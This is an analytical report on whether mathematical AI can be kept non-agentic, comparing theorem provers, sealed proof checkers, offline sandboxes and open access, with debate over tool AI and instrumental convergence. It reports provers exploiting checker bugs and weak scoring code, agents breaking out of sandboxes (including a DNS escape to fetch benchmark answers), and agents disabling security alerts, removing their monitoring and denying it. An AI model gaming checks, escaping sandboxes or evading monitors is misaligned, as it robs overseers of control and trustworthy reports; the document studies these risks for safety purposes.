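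In Lean, the closest thing to a block or a ramp is probably a lemma that helps to prove many theorems. Seed-Prover collected thousands of proven facts before it attempted the hardest problems, although ByteDance had designed it to do this. A large stock of lemmas helps a prover solve more mathematical problems but gives it no power over anything else.

AlphaProof is an imperfect example of a system whose knowledge is limited to its task, because it started from a pre-trained language model and may have kept some knowledge of the world, though such knowledge was of little use in its search. It is harder to argue that general coding agents that use Lean, such as Numina-Lean-Agent, are limited in this way.

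### Exploited checkers and scores

Provers have sometimes earned rewards in ways their developers didn't intend. DeepSeek trained its formal prover in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had missed, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and pointed to a technique the model often used for problems about the sizes of finite sets.

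*LeanTree* (2025) found that two of these PutnamBench proofs left a step unproved, and suggested that the small model might have learned to exploit a weakness in the proving environment. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found the same failure in at least three of the prover's claimed solutions. It traced the failure to a bug in the software around Lean's kernel. Because of the bug, the software could report success for a proof that had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and according to *Prover Agent* (2025), DeepSeek corrected its results in a second version of its paper.

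The bug can still affect anyone who uses an old version of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an audit that flagged another proof by the small model. The checking server had accepted the proof, and a scan for Lean's usual marker of an unfinished step had found nothing. The gap showed up in Lean's list of the axioms the proof relies on. Specialists later ran the same kind of check on the Riemann proof.

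Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to establish this, and the small model may have learned the faulty step from examples rather than from the reward. But once the checker accepts a false proof, training strengthens whatever produced it.

Misstated theorems can also give a prover undeserved credit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically checked about 10,000 formal problems from five collections and their variants, and found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions. Some of the variants contain the same problems. In one contest problem, the formal version assumed that a number was the smallest with a certain property, but defined the property so that no number could meet the requirement. Anything follows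 from an impossible assumption, so a very short proof was valid despite the mistake by the person who wrote the statement.

AlphaEvolve's programs have exploited scoring functions in a similar way, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was evaluation code that checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the code tests it only at whole numbers. The function *x*² − *x* passes every test, because it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at all other whole numbers. But it equals −1/4 at *x* = 1/2.

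*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry and likewise found that an apparently perfect score could come from weak tests or faulty scoring.

These failures can happen even when the model isn't trying to cheat. If a program exploits a flaw by accident and gets a high score, AlphaEvolve can keep it and build on it.

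### What the exploits show about wider aims

The exploits weaken one part of the case for the closed prover. The effects of a system's actions depend on the software that runs them, including its bugs, even if designers believe the actions can only build proofs. A sandbox's restrictions could depend on its software in the same way.

These exploits are poor evidence of wider aims. Each one raised a score inside the environment but gave the system no extra computers or lasting influence. It would be much more worrying if a prover gave up rewards to gain access to something it could use later, but none of these papers reports that.

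DeepSeek's small model produced proofs that exploited a fault in its checker, which doesn't even suggest that the model had the goal of finding true theorems. Omohundro expects almost all advanced goal-seeking systems to protect whatever measures their success from corruption, so a system with that goal would have a reason to keep its checker accurate. The model's behavior fits a system that training had shaped only to get proofs accepted.

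It is also far easier to stumble on a bug in a checker than on a way out of a sandbox. In each round of training, DeepSeek gave its prover 256 problems and took 32 attempts at each, which makes 8,192 proofs. If one proof in 1,000 happened to trigger a bug, this would occur about eight times per round, and the reward would make it more common. Leaving a sandbox would probably take several steps, with no reward until the end. If there were ten such steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by accident, the chance of all ten in one attempt would be

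(1/1,000)^10 = 10^(−30)

A prover that learned only by trial and error would almost never do this. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that knows what a sandbox is and what lies outside it, because such a model can plan the steps in advance. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a system knows about the wider world.

### Tools and risk are separate

A system with a tool can know very little about the world, and a system without tools can know a great deal.

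| System | Tools | Knowledge of the wider world | What its output reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Lean | Little | Lean, then readers of the proof |
| Olympiad text models of 2025 | None | A great deal | Readers of the text |
| General model with Lean in a sealed sandbox | Lean | A great deal | Lean, then readers of the proof |
| General agent with open access | Code, web and others | A great deal | Outside computers and people |

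A language model without tools has still learned about computers, companies, security and human behaviour from text. It can't act on this knowledge directly, but people who read its output may run its code, follow its advice or believe a false claim. An olympiad proof offers little opportunity to influence people in these ways, but the same model might also answer questions from millions of users. If it had harmful goals, it could pursue them through its readers, so lacking tools doesn't make it as safe as AlphaProof.

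A general model with Lean in a sandbox poses more risk than AlphaProof but less than an agent with open access. It may have as much knowledge of the world as the agent, but Lean gives it only verdicts and error messages. If the isolation failed, a general model might well be able to use a network connection, while AlphaProof probably could not, so the general model's safety depends much more on the isolation.

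Events in 2026 showed that developers can't assume their models will stay isolated. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

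These tests measured hacking rather than mathematical ability, so they provide little evidence of how often a prover would leave its sandbox. But METR's finding suggests that an agent can access outside systems just to raise its score, without seeking power for any other purpose. A developer that describes a mathematical agent as isolated should therefore be able to show how outsiders or its own staff tested the isolation.

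### What a proof checker can make safe

An important advantage of a sealed checker over other tools is that people can trust its verdict without trusting the model. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it shares their aims, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a falsehood. This holds only if the checker works properly and the statement means what people think it means.

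How much a model can influence people then depends on what leaves the sandbox. If mathematicians choose the theorems and see only Lean's verdicts, the model can't get a false theorem accepted, so it can mislead them only by failing to prove something it could have proved. If they also read the proof, they see definitions, lemmas and comments that the model chose. If the model also suggests which theorems to work on, it can influence the direction of their research. These extra outputs can help mathematicians understand results and find new questions, but each gives the model another way to influence them.

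Lean also checks only the finished proof. An agent with open access could do something harmful to find a proof, such as taking over other people's computers to extend its search, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof if it were correct.

*Provably safe systems* proposes that AI systems should have to prove that their recommended actions are safe. This is much harder than checking a theorem, because someone would have to describe the relevant part of the world formally. Experts make mistakes even when translating contest problems into Lean, and describing a power station or a computer network leaves far more room for error.

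A safe prover can also become part of an unsafe system. Sarma (2017) uses the term "domain-specific oracle" for a component that a larger AI system consults on one kind of question, and treats computer algebra software as a primitive example for mathematics. If the larger system is an agent with open access, it can use a proof for purposes that aren't represented in the prover, and isolating the prover doesn't limit that agent.

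### Does capable reasoning bring goals with it?

Researchers disagree about how much a restricted interface can reduce the danger from a capable model. One view is that capable reasoning brings goal-directedness with it, whatever the interface. Omohundro's claim covers advanced systems of any design, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising their instrumental reasons.

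Long proofs offer some support for this. A model that works on a theorem for days has to set intermediate goals, abandon those that fail and keep returning to the main problem. Training that rewards finished proofs strengthens these habits, and they might carry over to other tasks. If so, removing code and web access would limit what the model can do without changing its motives.

Developers could try to train away the motive to seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* discusses a planner that has flawed goals and understands how power would help it achieve them, but never considers plans that involve seeking it. The paper compares producing such a system to "a delicate dance", but says this might be easy in practice. Training would presumably penalise any power-seeking that developers could see.

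The opposing view is that a system's behaviour depends mainly on what it can access and what its training rewarded. AlphaGo fits this view well, since it could plan far ahead without developing any known aims outside the game. The Scientist AI proposal also relies partly on this view.

The people who developed the convergence argument allow for exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and that extra resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily get them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats convergence as an empirical claim, so evidence from real systems could count against it.

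In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an assumption behind the argument. He argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support it. On one kind of account, an action promotes a goal by making success more likely.

Suppose a prover has a 30% chance of proving a theorem with 10,000 search steps and a 40% chance with 20,000. If the harness stops every search at 10,000 steps, the chance stays at 30% however many computers the prover has. It then has an instrumental reason to gain resources only if it can also change the limit.

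A general model that behaves well in a sandbox could behave differently with open access, so its good behaviour there doesn't settle the disagreement. It might never seek resources in the sandbox because nothing it can do there would bring any. Similarly, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* observes that most people don't try to build a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar check. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that cooperates only while cooperation serves its goal.

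For a prover trained only on Lean's verdicts, access and reward seem enough to explain the reported behaviour, including the exploits. The disagreement over whether risk comes from reasoning or from access matters more for general models, which may bring knowledge and goals into the sandbox from earlier training. But neither side has much reason to object to the checker itself. A text-only model would also have any goals that come with reasoning, so withholding Lean wouldn't remove them, and a sealed checker gives a model almost no extra access.

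Training with a checker is a more serious concern, because rewards for long, successful proofs might make a model more persistent in pursuing goals. Having the model write proofs in ordinary language instead of a formal one doesn't by itself avoid this risk. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary language, and it learned from similar rewards given by another language model.

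## What it would cost to keep mathematical AI non-agentic

A developer can avoid the risks of AI agents by not building them, but it may fall behind rivals who do. Researchers were already arguing in 2012 about how large this disadvantage would be, when the main example of a useful AI that doesn't act was Google Maps.

### Tool AI and its critics

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that a charity working on the dangers of advanced AI seemed to assume such an AI would be an agent. An agent calculates which action would best serve some aim and carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation but only explains the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, compares many routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky proposed using much more powerful systems in the same way.

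He thought this was possible because intelligence seems to involve listing possible actions and scoring them before acting. A programmer could keep those steps and leave out the instructions to act. He said he wasn't highly confident of this.

Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can report what other data would be useful. He also allowed it a predetermined set of simple, safe actions for collecting data, such as querying a Google service. By this standard, a prover that submits lemmas to Lean could still be a tool, even though it acts and receives the result.

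*Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, a response from the charity's side, described Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle", a system that answers questions about what to do. Karnofsky had tried to distinguish his tool, which had no motivations, from the oracles in discussions he had seen, which were agents trapped in a box. A language model without code or web access may be closer to the trapped agent, because its training may have given it goals.

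Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. First, waiting for people slows tools down. If a person takes up half the time that a process needs, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. Second, agents will be better at thinking, because they can choose what to study, how long to compute and when to consult outside software. An agent can also decide not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The small gpt-oss model whose programming rating fell when it was given a terminal may not have learned this.

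Gwern counts even choosing how much computation to use as a kind of action. The olympiad models that reasoned for hours were already partly agents by that definition, so their success without tools doesn't refute his essay.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It adds that companies want more agentic systems because their customers do.

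In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questions whether very capable AI has to be a single agent. He describes a large collection of AI services that each do a limited task. In mathematics, one service might find papers, another write proofs and a third translate those proofs into Lean.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Scientist AI that is meant to have no goals of its own. It has a world model that proposes theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty. Such a system could estimate the probability that a conjecture is true and give a proof if it found one.

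None of these works is mainly about theorem proving, so their predictions for it are partly inferred. Karnofsky's tool AI should do well in mathematics, since a problem statement and a set of axioms are fixed data. Gwern's argument implies that agents will outperform tools, especially on problems that take many rounds of trial and error. On Drexler's view, limited services should together be able to do most of what one agent can. The Scientist AI proposal implies that an AI can do good mathematics without having goals.

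Published results can test only the first three predictions. The leading text-only models may have goals, so their scores measure only how much removing tools lowers performance. A Scientist AI might do much better or much worse, and nobody seems to have published olympiad scores for one.

### Results with and without tools

| Task | Best tool-free result | Best result with tools | Matched comparison? |
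|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 points | Five of six problems, with Lean | No |
| 2026 olympiad | 30 of 42 points | 42 of 42 points | No |
| AIME 2025 | 94.6% (GPT-5); 92.7% (o4-mini) | 99.5% (o4-mini) | Same model for o4-mini |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | Same model, perhaps unequal budgets |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None published | 97.6% | No |
| Multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices | None reported | 48 multiplications | No |
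| 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered | 8 (Deep Think, tools perhaps on) | 13 (Aletheia) | Partly; problems favored Aletheia |
| First Proof, first batch | None confirmed | 6 of 10 (Aletheia, two versions) | No |
| OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 | About 5 (Claude Fable, offline, code perhaps on) | 10 (Astra, tools partly disclosed) | No |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | None reported | Proved | No |
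| Riemann hypothesis | None reported | Proved | No |
| Rejecting wrong proofs | 62% on First Proof answers (OSVerify) | Any invalid proof in Lean, barring bugs | No |

Only the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam have clear same-model comparisons, and both tests grade only the final answer. In the research rows, "none" mostly means that nobody has reported trying, so it isn't evidence that a text-only model would fail.

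### The price for each kind of mathematics

Giving up tools lowers contest scores only slightly. The best confirmed text-only system of 2026 finished 12 points behind the systems with perfect scores, which is less than the value of two problems, and some of that gap surely came from differences between the models. A reasonable guess is that a strong developer's system would solve at most one or two fewer problems per exam paper without tools.

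On tests of final answers, the loss from giving up tools is moderate and easier to measure. Claude Mythos Preview scored 7.9 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Tool-free scores on that test had risen about four times as much in less than a year, so if progress was roughly steady, giving up tools set the developer back by less than three months.

Keeping AI non-agentic would probably most limit the search for constructions. A text-only model could still find a short formula by algebra, as may have happened with the Jacobian conjecture. But without scores to build on, it would fail to reach most records like AlphaEvolve's, or would take far longer. This is an inference from how the search works, since nobody has published a run without the scores.

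The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs tools to produce research proofs. Deep Think reproduced three of Aletheia's four new Erdős results, apparently with little benefit from search, and Claude Fable reportedly reproduced about half of Astra's ten results without the internet. But the developers behind the largest results of 2026 gave their models tools, presumably because they thought the tools were useful.

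Some of what research agents add doesn't depend on tools. Liu describes a recent proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance in its web interface, whereas Rethlas, using the same model with OSVerify as its checker, produced a correct proof automatically. As in Liu's other comparisons, the improvement probably came from better checking and organisation, which a developer could copy in a text-only system. Keeping AI non-agentic may therefore be only a modest handicap for short proofs, but the effect on a project as large as Navier–Stokes is unknown.

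Keeping mathematical AI non-agentic makes it almost no harder to know whether a proof is right if someone else formalises the finished text. If nobody does, the added difficulty grows as the mathematics gets harder. In tests Liu reports, OSVerify used a specially trained component and was set to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. It rejected 89.6% of the wrong solutions to Putnam problems but only 62.3% of the wrong answers to First Proof. The developers had deliberately used a weak model, and a stronger one would presumably do better.

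Even with strong models, it can be hard to know when to stop checking a proof in text. In another of Liu's examples, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

### Replacing tools with time or people

A text-only model might reach the same results a few months later. Google DeepMind needed formal tools to reach a silver-medal score in 2024, and a year later its text model reached gold. The world usually loses little if a theorem is proved a year later.

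A three-month lag matters more to a company that wants to be first. OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes run because of a rumour about other people's progress, and its agents found the argument in about 88 hours. Three months later, it could have come second. Much of the disadvantage of giving up tools is therefore the risk of losing to rivals, which a rule that applied to every developer would remove. Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents to outrace each other, and he answered that the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones.

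The lag could also grow on open problems, because a rival with tools can keep moving to harder ones. On a test, a slower developer eventually catches up because there is a maximum score.

People could instead run the code themselves and give the model the results. This is still an agentic affordance, because the model gets back the results of its requests, but a person can refuse a dangerous request. This would be slower. The Claude agent that worked on the zeta function in August made 53 tool calls in three and a half hours. If a person had spent 15 minutes reading and running each one, the calls would have added more than 13 hours, and the work would have taken nearly five times as long.

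This might be acceptable for one agent, but it wouldn't work for a group as large as OpenAI's. If 10,000 agents each made 53 calls, the staff would need

10,000 × 53 × 0.25 = 132,500 hours

or about 66 years of full-time work. A company would be tempted to let people approve requests without reading them. Gwern expects something similar wherever people supervise a capable system, because they gradually lose the skill to check it. In chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games increasingly turned on the people's own mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

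As of late 2026, people could still contribute more than approvals to AI mathematics. Hints from experts cut Pharos's time on the Hartshorne problem from about 20 hours to less than 12.

Mathematics may be an unusually easy case for non-agentic AI, since a model can work from axioms and published theorems, and people can check the answer without trusting the model. By contrast, a text-only system can't determine from theory alone whether a drug works, because someone has to test the drug on patients.

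But even when experiments are needed, the AI doesn't necessarily have to run them. Gwern describes a tool that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs and leaves the trials to doctors. If a trial takes 1,000 days and human review takes 10, removing the review makes the process only 1% faster. In mathematics, where a computation may take seconds, the person is much more likely to be the slowest part. Having people carry out a tool-free model's requests may therefore slow down mathematics more than medicine, even though the model loses less information in mathematics.

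### OpenAI's pause on tool use

OpenAI restricted tool use in its own research twice in 2026. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of what a leading developer loses without tools. The first followed the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later restored more limited code execution and reviewed individual projects before letting them resume.

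Help Net Security reports that the stricter security requirements caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures. OpenAI wrote that its August pause in reinforcement learning "did not halt all research". Despite the restrictions, the Navier–Stokes run began on 1 September with agents that could use code and a cached copy of the internet.

The second pause began with an agent training on a similar offline copy. On 20 September, it had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to contact other search engines directly. When those requests failed, it guessed that the task came from a published benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data from the offline copy, and searched the questions for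 the answer.

The agent also found a way out through the domain name system, which computers use to look up website addresses, because the sandbox still passed these lookups to the outside world. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, the agent hid questions in website names and received answers from a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 12 minutes of the first answer, but the agent kept working for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it.

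OpenAI cancelled that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The wording leaves it unclear whether all training stopped or only training with tools. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the fix and done more security testing.

The wider pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the date of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so it probably lasted less than 11 days.

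OpenAI hasn't said how much research it lost to the pause, in mathematics or anything else. It published its 722 manuscripts five days after the pause ended, but the model may have written them before the pause began. A pause of a week or so also wouldn't show how well the models would do the same work without tools. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to give its models the same problems in text alone and publish the results.

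OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence of which tools it values. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models and runs most evaluations without live internet access. The agents use browsers and run code inside an "offline world" of stored web pages, and can communicate only with other authorised agents. Clubic adds that Anthropic had cut internet access from all its internal evaluations about two weeks earlier. OpenAI evidently wanted to keep code and a stored library even while giving up live access for now.

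The incident is also a problem for a developer who plans to train a model with tools and remove them later. ByteDance's prover suggests that the model would keep much of what it learned from the tools. But OpenAI's agent escaped during training, so a ban that covered only finished models wouldn't have prevented the escape.

### Four policies

A developer that gave its models no tools could still compete for olympiad gold and would probably find some research proofs. It would miss most of the kind of constructions AlphaEvolve finds, and its models would get no outside feedback during long searches. The models could affect the world only through people who read their answers.

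If a proof checker is the model's only tool, the model gets reliable feedback on each lemma and can find the one correct proof among thousands of attempts. The evidence that this solves more contest problems is weak, but a checker that accepts only proofs gives the model very little extra ability to affect other systems. The developer has to enforce that restriction because Lean is also a programming language. A model that could submit any Lean file could run programs, which in an ordinary installation can read files or start other software, so the checker would need its own sandbox.

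With code and an offline library, AI can do much more mathematics. AlphaEvolve's constructions depend on code, and OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result using code and stored web pages, so even a project of that size didn't need the live internet.

Keeping the sandbox closed is difficult. Before OpenAI resumed training, it had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, in some cases through previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as concluding that it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI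 told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computation it covers, OpenAI estimated, which for the Navier–Stokes run would be roughly $1.3 million at public prices. Monitoring can also fail. In early October, according to Clubic, one OpenAI agent turned off alerts to the security team during a programming task, and another removed its own monitoring module and denied having done so.

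A sandbox for mathematics could be much stricter than OpenAI's. A prover doesn't have to practise browsing or using apps. It could run short programs on a machine with no network connection, keep its library as ordinary files, and have no access to the software that monitors it. The September agent escaped through a lookup service that such a machine wouldn't need.

For a developer starting with no tools, adding the checker increases the model's reach the least. But allowing offline code probably improves its mathematics the most, and with isolation this strict it should still add little reach. The evidence is incomplete, because no developer has published results for one model under all four policies. The estimate of added reach also depends on the isolation being as good as the developer believes.

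Full access looks like the worst trade-off. It gives a model the newest papers and lets it contact people or use outside computers, but nobody has published a test of how much more mathematics a model can do with it than with a good offline library. Aletheia's web searches mostly helped it find existing solutions, many of which could have been in such a library. A model limited to the library would mainly miss recent work, and a developer could reduce that gap by having staff add new papers every week.
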